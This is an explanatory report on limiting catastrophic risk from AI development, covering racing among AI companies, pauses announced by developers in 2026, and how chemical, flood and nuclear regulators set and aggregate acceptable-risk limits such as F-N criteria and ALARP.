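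Gan sets the risk from three racing companies at 75%, a figure taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, the risk is 53% with two companies and 81% with four or five. A rule holding all three companies to the pace that is best for them jointly would cut the risk from 75% to 6%. The 75% is an input, so the results are useful for comparing policies but not for predicting a catastrophe. When Gan starts from 25% instead, the same rule cuts the risk to 3.8%.

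If only one of the three companies slows down to that pace, its rivals slow down partway, cutting the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as the one from the common rule. With a smaller prize, the rivals could respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

Gan also finds that companies partly cancel out safety improvements by racing faster. If safety research became 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if companies kept to their old speed. Because they would speed up, it would settle at 66%. A regulator that subtracted the full benefit of a new safeguard from its total could therefore underestimate the risk.

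There is some experimental evidence as well as theory. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simple race game responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. This agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' result that weak teams take more risk when they know only their own capability. Participants don't have a company's lawyers, investors or regulators, so the experiment supports the direction of the effect more than its size.

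### Can restraint spread?

The same arithmetic applies when competitive pressure pushes risk down. If one developer in the invented case halved the risk of its next release, from 0.1% to 0.05%, and its four rivals each cut theirs by a quarter, to 0.075%, the total would fall by 0.15 percentage points, with two-thirds of the reduction coming from the rivals.

Developers showed restraint in 2026. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after the incident with the outside chatbot, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

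Anthropic then delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the delay was meant to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted it. He called six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A reader of the post, RogerDearnaley, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

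These accounts don't show whether any company slowed down because another had. OpenAI's September pause followed a failure of its own. Anthropic's delay came after Amodei called for a slowdown in an essay that September. Fudenberg and Koh report that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support for the idea, though that is easier than slowing down.

The direct effect of the Anthropic delay also looks small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), modelled it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, roughly a twentieth of the six weeks. The delay could matter more as a signal if it persuaded rivals that they could slow down without losing their position.

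The frameworks are better evidence that caution can spread. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and by GovAI's count 11 other companies had followed by early 2026, many of them using it as a model. Many companies had also promised governments in Seoul that they would publish one, so imitation was not the only cause. Because companies have copied each other before, GovAI worries about what others will do now that Anthropic has dropped its implied promise to pause.

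To include such reactions in a total, a regulator would need to know how each developer's risk would change if a rival relaxed its safeguards or delayed a model. The clauses on competitors specify what would trigger a response, but not how large it would be.

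## Setting the total risk that society will tolerate

The invented case limits the total risk to a 0.1% yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people, a figure chosen only to keep the arithmetic easy. Regulators of chemical plants, railways and dams have had to justify real limits for decades. Their methods can be applied to AI, but the limits they set differ enormously.

### Why a limit on individual risk is not enough

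Many regulators limit individual risk, the yearly chance that a hazard kills one particular person. According to the TU Delft textbook chapter *Safety Standards*, the usual limits lie between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. Facing a risk of 1 in a million every year would shorten a person's life expectancy by about one day.

A limit on each person's risk stops a few people from bearing far more risk than everyone else, but it does not cap the number of deaths. TU Delft gives the example of a car with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a fatal technical failure. If 1,000 people own one, about one person dies per century, but if 10 million people do, 100 die every year, even though each owner's risk is the same.

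The gap between the individual and total limits is widest for a hazard that reaches the whole world. An individual limit of 1 in a million a year, applied to 8 billion people, would permit 8,000 deaths a year. The twenty releases in the invented case cause 20 expected deaths a year, which is a risk of 1 in 400 million per person. They would fall far below the individual limit but exceed the total limit twentyfold.

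A limit on societal risk has the opposite weakness. An oil pipeline that avoids cities may have a low societal risk and still put one small community in serious danger, as Ehrhart and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories explain in the Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020). They therefore recommend setting limits on both individual and societal risk.

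### The F-N criterion

The usual limit on societal risk is an F-N criterion, a line that a system's F-N curve should not cross:

F = C / N^a

F is the highest tolerable yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. C is the limit for accidents that kill at least one person, so changing C moves the whole line up or down. The exponent a determines how quickly the limit tightens as accidents get larger. An accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer if a = 1, and a hundred times rarer if a = 2.

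Ehrhart and colleagues list formulas from many countries. Three of them, all for hazardous installations, give these limits per year:

| Deaths (N) | Hong Kong: 0.001 / N | Belgium: 0.01 / N² | Netherlands: 0.001 / N² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a billion |

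The Hong Kong and Belgian lines meet at 10 deaths and differ by a factor of 100 at 1,000 deaths, entirely because their exponents differ. The Dutch line is as steep as the Belgian one, but its C is ten times smaller, so it is ten times stricter at every number of deaths.

TU Delft calls a line with a = 1 risk-neutral, because N multiplied by F is the same all along it, and calls a line with a = 2 risk-averse. If a plant were exactly on Hong Kong's line, accidents that kill 100 to 1,000 people would account for as many expected deaths as accidents that kill 10 to 100. On the Belgian or Dutch line, the larger accidents would account for only a tenth as many as the smaller ones.

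Supporters of the steeper line point out that the public reacts more strongly to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. This is a weak reason on its own, because a regulator that spends more to prevent a death in a large accident may have less left to prevent deaths in small ones. A better reason is that large disasters do damage that a count of deaths leaves out. The Health Council of the Netherlands, in *Risk is more than just a number* (1996), observed that risk analyses often neglect indirect effects, such as lost jobs, though these can matter most. An engineered pandemic could overwhelm hospitals and disrupt food supplies, so a = 2 is easier to defend for AI catastrophes than for fires at a depot.

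### Two lines instead of one

If regulators draw a single line, a small change in an uncertain estimate can turn an acceptable plant into a forbidden one. Many regulators therefore draw two lines. Above the upper line, they permit an activity only in exceptional circumstances. Below the lower line, they normally ask for no further reduction. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until the cost of further cuts is grossly disproportionate to their benefit. The American standard for liquefied natural gas plants, NFPA 59A, sets the upper line at 0.001 / N a year and the lower line at 0.00001 / N a year, where N is the number of deaths. For 1,000 deaths, the limits are 1 in a million and 1 in 100 million a year.

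Suppose a regulator in the invented case set the upper line at 0.1% a year for an event that kills 1,000 people and the lower line at 0.001%, and the developers' total risk was 0.05%. A new safeguard would cut the total by 0.01 percentage points, preventing 0.1 expected deaths a year. If the regulator values each life at $10 million, the safeguard is worth $1 million a year. If the regulator also takes "grossly disproportionate" to mean more than ten times the benefit, the developers must adopt the safeguard unless it costs more than $10 million a year.

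Koessler and colleagues report that critics find the ALARP rule vague and blame it for excessive caution and stifling innovation. Its advantage is that a company can't stop improving safety as soon as its risk falls below the upper limit.

The rule also depends on whose costs count. A developer that delays a model alone may lose customers to its rivals, and could argue that this loss makes the delay disproportionate. But most of that loss is not a cost to society, because the rivals gain the customers. If all developers delayed together, few customers would move, though everyone would wait longer for the benefits. A regulator should therefore assess the costs of a measure as if every developer had to adopt it.

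### Three ways to choose the level

A regulator can start from the risks people already accept. Starr, whose 1969 work Ehrhart and colleagues cite, concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times higher than involuntary ones. A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences built this idea into a formula that multiplies a reference risk by a policy factor. The reference is the risk to young men in traffic, 1 in 10,000 a year. The factor is 100 for mountain climbing, 1 for driving, 0.1 for living with flood risk and 0.01 for living near a factory that brings no benefit.

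The same committee proposed a limit on the total risk from an activity across the whole country:

expected deaths per year + 3 × standard deviation ≤ 100 × policy factor

The standard deviation measures how widely the yearly number of deaths varies, so rare disasters count for more than frequent small accidents with the same average. If every catastrophe in the invented case kills exactly 1,000 people, the total limit of 0.1% gives 1 expected death and a standard deviation of about 32. The left side of the formula then comes to 96, which is just within the 100 allowed by the factor for an activity like driving, but far above the 10 allowed for flooding and the 1 allowed for a factory. The result therefore depends on the factor, which is difficult to choose for AI because people who never use a model share the risk with those who do. The committee also designed the formula for the Netherlands,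 so a global version would need a different constant.

This approach assumes that accident statistics show what society has chosen to accept, but people may put up with a risk because they don't know about it or can't avoid it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses existing risks more cautiously. It aims to keep the risk of death from a reactor accident below a thousandth of the risk that people nearby already face from all accidents, which in 1983 meant 5 in 10 million a year. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* similarly says that industry should not significantly increase the risks of daily life for people who have not consented. In the invented pathogen scenario, where the yearly chance of an attack without AI is 0.2%, a thousandth of the existing risk would be 2 in a million a year.

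According to Koessler and colleagues, most regulators appear to have copied limits from other industries or countries. This saves effort, and companies can hardly call a limit unreasonable if others already meet it. But regulators can keep reusing an old judgement without checking whether it fits the new hazard.

**Cost-benefit analysis** sets the limit according to what society gains. Maritime regulators used airlines' revenues and safety record to calculate how much benefit should outweigh one death, then applied that ratio to ships. If the ratio were $1 billion per death (an invented figure), a shipping sector that earned $10 billion a year would be allowed up to ten deaths a year. Ehrhart and colleagues reject the method for rail transport because it puts a price on life and because an economic downturn could make an approved activity unacceptable.

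Koessler and colleagues think AI may need cost-benefit analysis anyway, since perhaps no other industry offers comparable benefits. They warn that measuring those benefits by revenue would leave out many of them, such as fundamental scientific advances. If the limit covers all developers, adding up each developer's estimate of its benefits would also make the limit too high, because a fifth model similar to four others may add little benefit for users but a full share of risk.

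### What the survey of existing limits found

Koessler and colleagues summarise the survey by Ehrhart and colleagues as showing that the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. The survey's own formula for the British limit gives 1 in 10 million at the lenient end. These are its limits per year for 1,000 deaths:

| Limit | What it applies to | Unacceptable above | Acceptable below |
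|---|---|---|---|
| UK, dangerous goods | Communities near roads, railways and ports | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| NFPA 59A | One gas plant | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million |
| Belgium | One installation | 1 in 100 million | Same line |
| Netherlands | One installation | 1 in a billion | Same line |
| Switzerland | One installation, or 100 metres of road tunnel | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 billion |

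The upper limits differ by a factor of 100,000, so an AI regulator could find a precedent for almost any number it chose. The 2% yearly risk in the invented case exceeds all of them, at 200 times the British upper limit and 20 million times the Swiss one. But if the total risk were 1 in a million, the choice of limit would determine whether it was tolerable. That risk would be in the British ALARP region, exactly at the upper limit of NFPA 59A, and 1,000 times too high for Switzerland.

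The limits differ partly because they cover different things. The Swiss limit applies to one installation, so a thousand installations at the limit would together have a yearly risk of about 1 in a million. A regulator that applied the Swiss limit to all AI developers together would be far stricter than Switzerland is with its chemical industry.

Dutch transport limits show the same problem. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the limit is 1 in 100 million a year per kilometre of route. A 100-kilometre route at that limit along its whole length would have a total risk of 1 in a million a year, 1,000 times the Dutch limit for an installation. Ehrhart and colleagues recommend limiting the risk of the whole route, because dividing by distance makes a long route look safer than a short one with the same total. A limit per AI release likewise fails to limit the total risk from many releases.

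Limits also differ in legal force. Dutch authorities may permit an installation whose risk exceeds the line if they give reasons, and they must justify the risk even when it is below the line.

### Stuart Russell's limit for extinction

The best-known numerical proposal for AI comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, in an interview with Whitworth (2025), *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*. Russell starts from an acceptable nuclear meltdown risk of 1 in 10 million a year. Extinction would be far worse, so Russell limits that risk to between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion, and concludes that today's AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous.

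Those ratios imply a yearly extinction risk of 0.1%. Some company heads have given much higher figures for AI catastrophe, though not as yearly rates: 25% from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, 20% from Elon Musk and 10% from Google's Sundar Pichai. Even 10% spread evenly over 20 years would be about 0.5% a year, which would make Russell's ratios five times too low.

The nuclear comparison is less secure. Koch, in The New World, reports that Russell put the acceptable risk of a meltdown at 1 in a million, ten times higher than the figure in the interview. Nuclear regulators set looser limits than either figure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 a year, and Finland and France require it to be below 1 in 100,000, although core damage does not always harm people outside the plant. Koch reports that Russell also compares the limit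 for AI with the risk of extinction from an asteroid, about 1 in 100 million. That comparison gives a clearer reason for the limit, which is that AI should not be more likely than an asteroid to end humanity.

A practical objection is that nobody could confirm such a low risk by testing. To show with 95% confidence that a system's risk is below 1 in 100 million a year, a developer would need about 300 million system-years of operation without a catastrophe. The developer would have to rely on a theoretical argument instead, and none exists for current models. Russell accepts this consequence and argued in a statement to the US Senate that developers should have to demonstrate safety rigorously to regulators. The limit would then in effect ban any system that might escape human control until somebody can prove it safe.

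One could also reply that a limit for nuclear power reflects the benefits of electricity, while AI's benefits might be far larger. Koessler and colleagues would allow a looser limit for larger benefits. This argument is much weaker for extinction than for accidents that leave survivors to enjoy those benefits. According to NDTV, Russell has also asked governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence, which would let them treat extinction separately.

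### Can an F-N line reach extinction?

A regulator could derive a limit on extinction risk by extending an F-N line to 8 billion deaths. Hong Kong's formula gives 1 in 8 trillion a year, and the British upper line gives 1 in 80 billion. The Dutch formula, with a = 2, gives about 1 in 64 sextillion (64 followed by 21 zeros). Russell's limit is 8,000 to 80,000 times looser than Hong Kong's. All three extended lines are also far below the asteroid risk that Russell cites, so AI would have to be much safer than nature to meet them.

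Regulators never meant these lines to cover so many deaths. Hong Kong and Belgium forbid any installation that could kill more than 1,000 people, and the Swiss upper line ends at 10,000 deaths. Ehrhart and colleagues point out that forbidding an accident sets its permitted frequency at zero, and nobody can prove that an accident will never happen, so many analysts extend the line downwards instead. At 8 billion deaths, the permitted frequency depends almost entirely on an exponent that regulators chose for accidents a million times smaller.

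An F-N line also counts only people who are killed, while extinction would also prevent all later generations from being born. On one view in ethics, this adds nothing to the count, because people who never exist cannot lose anything. On another, it is most of what makes extinction bad. If humanity would otherwise have lasted a million years, with 8 billion people alive at a time and lifespans of 100 years, about 80 trillion people would never live. Counting them as deaths would make a line with a = 1 stricter by a factor of 10,000, and a line with a = 2 stricter by a factor of 100 million.

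Extinction needs its own limit, however that dispute is settled. A disaster that killed 99% of people and one that killed everyone would be at almost the same point on an F-N graph, yet humanity could recover only from the first. A yearly limit also has to hold for a long time if later generations are to exist. At a yearly extinction risk of 0.1%, humanity has an even chance of surviving 700 years. At 1 in 100 million a year, the chance of extinction over 10,000 years would be 0.01%. A regulator could start with the risk it would accept over such a period and work back to a yearly limit.

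### Who should decide?

No calculation can show that a level of risk is acceptable. Ehrhart and colleagues call acceptability a subjective judgement, which analysis can inform but not replace. Someone therefore needs the authority to make that judgement.

Abrahamsen and Aven (2012), in *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities*, compared how Norway and Britain set risk acceptance criteria for offshore oil. Norwegian regulations required each operator to write its own criteria for major accidents, on the principle that the operator is fully responsible for finding and controlling its hazards, while in Britain the authorities wrote them. They used expected utility theory, which ranks choices by the value of their outcomes weighted by probability, and concluded that criteria written by industry would not generally serve society.

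An invented example shows why the risk a developer accepts might differ from the risk society would tolerate. A release would earn its developer $500 million but has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost the public $1 trillion and bankrupt the developer, which is worth $100 billion. The developer's expected loss is $100 million, so it gains by going ahead. The public's expected loss is $1 billion, so the release is worthwhile for society only if its benefits to the public exceed that amount.

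Competition adds to this conflict of interest. Russell, quoted by Fortune (2026), believes the heads of the main AI companies each want to "disarm" but can't do it alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. If he is right, a chief executive who wanted a strict limit could keep to it only if it bound every company.

The argument for letting developers set the limit is that they know their own models and users. A regulator without that knowledge could choose a limit that is impossible to check or that blocks harmless work. Developers' knowledge is a good reason to involve them in estimating the risk, but it gives them no special insight into how much risk the public should bear. The Health Council separates the two jobs, with a risk assessor estimating the risk and the government deciding whether it is tolerable after hearing from the people affected. Koessler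 and colleagues also consider regulators the most legitimate actors to set risk thresholds, although they encourage companies to experiment with their own in the meantime.

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts on AI policy to respond to 98 statements in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. Participants generally agreed that several groups should set thresholds, not companies alone or governments alone. They worried that conflicts of interest would influence the process and that companies might underestimate risks to stay below a threshold. They also agreed that thresholds should be justified, but did not agree on how.

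Most of the invited experts came from the OECD's AI network, so the results reflect the opinions of policy specialists more than those of the public. The survey had no direct question about whether thresholds were a good idea, and some participants doubted that they were. The survey's main finding is compatible with Abrahamsen and Aven's conclusion if companies, researchers and affected people advise on the limit and a public authority makes the final decision.

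A further question is which public authority should set the limit on total risk. The Dutch flood committee wanted to judge societal risk mainly at the national level, because local risks add up. The same reasoning suggests a worldwide limit for AI, because an AI catastrophe could kill people anywhere. If five governments each allowed their own developers a combined 0.1% yearly risk of an event that kills at least 1,000 people, the world's total could reach almost 0.5%.

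## From a national limit to a limit for each plant

A company can't tell from a limit on total risk what it may do. Industrial regulators mostly set limits for a single plant, pipeline or reactor instead. Each operator then has a clear rule, but the total risk depends on how many plants there are.

### Britain's limit for each site

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) gives the main British limit on large accidents. HSE regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The limit applies to "a single major industrial activity", such as all the chemical plant that one company controls in one location, a cross-country pipeline, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods.

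In 2009 Britain had about 1,400 major-hazard sites, according to O'Donnell. If every one of them sat exactly at the limit, the country could expect

1,400 × 1/5,000 = 0.28 such accidents a year

or one every three and a half years, with at least 14 expected deaths a year. Twice as many sites would mean twice as many accidents, and no site would have broken the rule.

Real accidents have been much rarer. The explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in 1974 killed 28 people, and no onshore chemical accident in Britain has killed 50 in the half-century since. At a rate of 0.28 a year, there would have been about 14 such accidents. The actual total must therefore be far below what the limit permits, though fifty years without such an accident can only show, with 95% confidence, that it is below about 0.06 a year.

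The HSE also estimated the risk at each site, and O'Donnell reports that about 50 sites exceeded the criterion. If those 50 had been exactly at the limit, they would together have had a 1% chance a year of such an accident. Their total was higher, but the number of sites over the limit isn't enough to work out by how much. The other 1,350 sites could have added anything from almost nothing to 27 percentage points. Some of the 50 may have been safer than estimated, because the HSE has to assume that a site holds the largest quantity of dangerous material that its permit allows.

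The HSE derived its limit for one company's site from Canvey Island, where several companies' plants threatened the same residents. The advisory committee's limit for ports, also based on Canvey, allowed the same frequency for a larger accident, one that kills 500. If the allowed frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for one site is ten times stricter than the limit for a port. An area with ten sites at their limits would then reach the committee's limit, and an area with twenty would reach double it. The HSE doesn't explain the difference in this way, and it has no rule that tightens the limit for a site with many other sites nearby.

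The HSE also does not enforce the limit strictly. It describes its criteria as guidelines to interpret with common sense. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers the major-hazard regulations, states that HSE policy is not to enforce risk reduction where societal risk is the only concern. Operators should voluntarily adopt measures that cost little, and larger improvements may have to wait until old plant needs replacing.

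### Attempts to count what accumulates around a site

In 2007 the British government asked whether it should use societal risk more widely. HSE's *Proposals for revised policies to address societal risk* records that 97% of the 76 people and organisations that answered the question wanted it considered in the control of major-hazard sites. Operators thought it unfair to pay for extra safety measures when a site's societal risk rose because a council had allowed houses to be built next to it. Most respondents agreed that whoever increases the risk should pay for the measures this requires, the operator for changes on the site and the developer for changes around it.

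The HSE then ran trials in three local authority areas with seven major-hazard sites between them. It calculated the risk to the existing population and to the population expected once the local development plans were complete. It also mapped the expected deaths per year in each hectare, where more than 0.01 would mark a place as unsuitable for further building. O'Donnell expected the new approach to begin in 2010 or 2011, but the HSE software that produces planning advice still uses the method in place since 2002.

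Ireland is trying something similar. In *Amendments to Guidance on Technical Land-use Planning* (2026), its Health and Safety Authority proposes a new section on cumulative risk, because several developments that are each acceptable alone may be unacceptable side by side. The section would draw on the scaled risk integral, a British measure from 1999 that combines risk and population in one number.

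O'Donnell warns that measures of this type can produce inconsistent decisions if they give extra weight to large accidents, because a builder can lower the score by splitting one development into several applications ("salami slicing"). Suppose a measure raises the number of people at risk to the power 1.4. A development of 100 homes with one person in each scores 631, while ten separate applications for 10 homes score about 25 each, or 251 in total. Splitting the development cuts the score by 60%, even though the number of homes is the same. To prevent this, the regulator has to score all the developments together.

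### Deriving a plant's limit from a national one

The Dutch flood-defence committee described in the previous section worked in the other direction. It set a limit for the whole country first:

E + kσ ≤ 100β

Here E is the expected number of deaths per year, σ is the standard deviation of that number, k is the committee's multiplier of 3, and β is the policy factor. TU Delft gives the corresponding limit for one plant and credits it to a 1998 paper by Vrijling, van Hengel and Houben, *Acceptable risk as a basis for design*.

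The derivation is short. Suppose a country has n similar plants. Each has a probability p per year of an accident that kills exactly N people, and the accidents are independent. Then

E = n × p × N

σ = N × √(n × p × (1 − p)), which is very close to N × √(n × p) when p is small

Dividing E by σ gives √(n × p). If accidents are rare even across the whole country, this ratio is small, so E adds little and can be dropped. The national limit becomes

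k × N × √(n × p) ≤ 100β

Squaring both sides and solving for p gives the limit for one plant:

p ≤ C / N², where C = (100β / (k × √n))²

This is an F-N line with an exponent of 2, because the standard deviation is proportional to the number of deaths but only to the square root of the probability.

Because √n is squared, C is proportional to 1/n. In effect, the formula fixes a national frequency for accidents of each size and divides it equally among the plants. With β = 0.03, k = 3 and n = 1,000,

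C = (3 / (3 × √1,000))² = 1/1,000 = 0.001

which is the line that the Netherlands uses for a single installation. The next table keeps β and k the same and changes the number of plants:

| Plants | C needed to meet the national limit | One plant's limit for 100 deaths, per year | National frequency if C stays at 0.001 and every plant is at its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
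| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.0005 | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |

If a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that kills 100 people, the standard deviation is 1 death. TU Delft's textbook gives 0.1, which would be right if the 100 people faced separate dangers. The N² in the limit follows only if one accident kills them all.

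The agreement with the Dutch line is also weaker evidence than it looks. TU Delft shows that one set of values reproduces the line, but this doesn't mean that regulators chose it that way, and other values work equally well. With β = 0.01, the committee's factor for a factory that brings its neighbours no benefit, the formula gives C = 0.001 for about 111 plants. With β = 0.1, the factor for flooding, it gives the same C for about 11,000 plants.

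### Where the derivation breaks down

Dropping E makes little difference for large accidents. If 1,000 plants are each exactly on the Dutch line, the left side of the national rule is 3 + 1/N, and the limit is 3. This exceeds the limit by about 3% for accidents that kill 10 people and 0.3% for those that kill 100.

The assumption that each plant can have only one size of accident matters more. A real plant might have small fires, large fires and explosions, and its F-N curve could touch the line at every point. If all 1,000 plants had curves that followed the line from 10 deaths to 1,000, every plant would still pass, but the left side would be about 9.8, more than three times the national limit. Evans and Høj's objection to adding F-N limits, described earlier, applies here too.

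Independence is the most fragile assumption. TU Delft uses the same formula for the roughly 100 Dutch dike rings, areas that dikes and high ground protect from flooding. With β = 0.1, C is 0.11. But one storm can flood many areas at once, as the North Sea surge of 1953 did. If all 100 always flooded together, the standard deviation would be proportional to n instead of √n:

C = (100β / (k × n))² = (10 / 300)² = 0.0011

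Each dike ring would need a limit a hundred times stricter. The real situation is somewhere between the two cases, and a regulator who didn't know where couldn't tell which limit would meet the national rule. In this respect, AI developers that share training methods are more like dike rings on one coast than chemical plants in different towns.

### What the Netherlands did in practice

Dutch authorities applied the line to one installation at a time. *Multi layer safety* (Vrijling, 2014) describes it as advisory, while the limit on individual risk was 1 in a million a year. *Rituals in Risk Evaluation for Land-Use Planning* (Van Xanten, Pietersen and colleagues, 2013) adds that authorities had to justify changes in societal risk, for example when somebody wanted to build near an existing plant. Because C is fixed, a new plant elsewhere did not tighten the line for the others.

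To make the limits enforceable, the government also prescribed how to calculate the risk. Tests had shown that different programs could give very different results for the same plant, and legislators did not want a company's permit to depend on an analyst's choice of model. From 2006 everybody had to use the same program, with most of the inputs fixed in advance.

Van Xanten and colleagues studied what this meant for road tanker explosions at filling stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas. The results were consistent, but small changes in the fixed inputs would have moved the safety zone far. At one type of station, the boundary where individual risk falls to 1 in a million was 50 metres from the filling point. Raising the assumed chance of an explosion during unloading by half moved the boundary to 100 metres, and a tenfold increase moved it to 190 metres.

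A tenfold error was quite possible. The failure rate for pressure vessels came from studies done between 1969 and 1975, mainly of steam vessels, and the Rijnmond study had cut it by a factor of at least ten without a thorough explanation. British analysts used a probability 40 to 140 times higher for the same type of explosion at fixed installations. However, the Dutch program gave relatively high estimates of how many people the heat would kill, which offset some of the difference.

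Because every plant uses the same failure rate, an error in that rate does not average out in a national total. If the rate is ten times too low, the part of the total calculated from it is ten times too low, and checking each plant against the rules won't reveal the error. Because the inputs were fixed, extra precautions also counted for little, so a company could make its plant safer without lowering its calculated risk.

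Vrijling did propose adding up the risks of the plants in a region, but to decide how large an accident the emergency services should prepare for. Fire and ambulance services tended to prepare for a disaster with a probability of 1 in a million a year, a figure taken from a single plant's permit. Vrijling would combine the F-N curves of all installations in the region and choose the size of accident at which one more rescue worker is just worth the cost. If a worker costs €100,000 a year and would save one person in the accident, and a life is valued at €1 million, that is the accident expected about once in ten years.

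### Nuclear targets for each reactor

American nuclear regulation also works plant by plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal for people living within a mile of a plant is that a reactor accident should add no more than a thousandth to their existing risk of accidental death. A second goal applies the same fraction to the risk of fatal cancer for people within ten miles. Building another plant in a different state changes neither goal.

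Checking those goals means working out how the weather would carry radioactive material from the reactor to people nearby. Regulators therefore also use a simpler target for each reactor, a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. Core damage means that the fuel overheats badly enough to break down or melt.

The world has about 440 power reactors. If all of them were exactly at this target, there would be

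440 × 1/10,000 = 0.044 core-damage events a year

or one in about 23 years. For the 94 reactors in the United States alone, it would be one in about 106 years. If the world built three times as many reactors to the same standard, the interval would shrink from 23 years to under 8.

The record roughly matches the target, depending on how accidents are counted. Power reactors have operated for about 20,000 reactor-years, so a rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year would give about two core-damage events. Three well-known accidents have occurred, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. If the true average were two, chance would produce three or more about a third of the time. But three reactors melted at Fukushima, which brings the number of damaged reactors to five, and chance would produce five or more separate events only about 5% of the time. Smaller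 accidents, such as the partial fuel melting at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980, raise the count further.

Chernobyl's designers never had to meet the American target, so this comparison checks the world's reactors rather than American regulation. At the target rate, the United States would have had about half an event by now, on average, and it has had one. Neither comparison can prove that the target has been met, because that would take about 30,000 reactor-years without any core damage, or 68 years for today's reactors.

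### Why Fukushima changed the unit of analysis

Whether Fukushima counts as one event or three mattered because most risk studies before 2011 examined one reactor and assumed that the others on the site were running normally. That made the calculation manageable but left out accidents that affect several reactors at once.

At Fukushima, the earthquake cut the site off from the electricity grid, and the tsunami then flooded most of the backup generators. Problems at one reactor also affected others. An explosion at reactor 1 damaged cables and hoses that workers had just laid. Hydrogen from reactor 3 travelled through shared ventilation pipes into the building of reactor 4, which exploded even though that reactor had no fuel in its core. In one case sharing equipment helped, because a surviving generator at reactor 6 also supplied reactor 5, and workers shut both down safely.

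An invented site with four reactors shows what a study of one reactor at a time can miss. Each reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year and therefore just meets the target. A tenth of that risk comes from earthquakes that would damage all four. The site then has:

- 3.6 chances in 10,000 a year that exactly one core is damaged (ignoring coincidences)
- 0.1 chances in 10,000 a year that all four are damaged
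- 3.7 chances in 10,000 a year of at least one damaged core

Adding the four separate studies gives 4 in 10,000, a slight overestimate of the chance of an accident. The sum doesn't show the chance of losing all four reactors, which is 1 in 100,000. If the risks were independent, that chance would be about 1 in 10 quadrillion (1 followed by 16 zeros).

Analysts studying a whole site start by listing every reactor and spent-fuel pool and the states each can be in, since one reactor may be shut for refuelling while the others run. They separate events that begin at one reactor, such as a broken pipe, from those that affect several, such as an earthquake or the loss of the grid. They then join the reactors' fault trees wherever the reactors share equipment, staff or a design that could fail in the same way. If each reactor's own study relied on the same spare generator, analysts now include it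 only once, so they don't count it as supplying two reactors if it has power for only one.

Next, the analysts trace how one accident could cause or worsen another, through explosions, fire, or radiation that keeps workers away. Finally, they calculate the frequency and size of releases from the whole site. They usually can't study every combination, so they set aside the least important ones. Human actions are especially hard to estimate, because a crew that could manage one damaged reactor may not be able to manage three.

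Such a study produces a frequency per site, but the core-damage target is per reactor. Applying the same figure to a whole site would require each of the four invented reactors to be nearly four times safer than a lone reactor. Multiplying the target by four would let the site have almost four times the accident frequency of a single-reactor site, with the same people living nearby. The first option protects the neighbours better, but the second treats the reactors equally and avoids an incentive to build four separate sites, which would expose more people to some risk.

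### How good a rule is a limit for each plant?

The strongest argument for a limit on each plant is that its operator can be held to it. An operator knows its own tanks and can change them, but it can't control what a rival does, and a court would be reluctant to punish it for that. A regulator can also judge one application without studying every other plant in the country. In the British consultation, a third of respondents asked for a robust and transparent standard method, the most common request, and this is much easier to provide for one site than for a nation.

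Fairness is a weaker argument for equal limits. They treat companies alike, but a family beside three plants may face three times the risk of a family beside one. They also give a small depot the same allowance as a large refinery, and a company that splits its refinery into two legally separate sites may get two allowances.

Jongejan (2008) argues in *How safe is safe enough?* that people who demand uniform limits on societal risk confuse equity with efficiency. On this view, a limit on individual risk protects each person from bearing an unfair share of the risk. A limit on societal risk should reduce total risk at a reasonable cost, so it should differ where the cost of reducing risk differs considerably.

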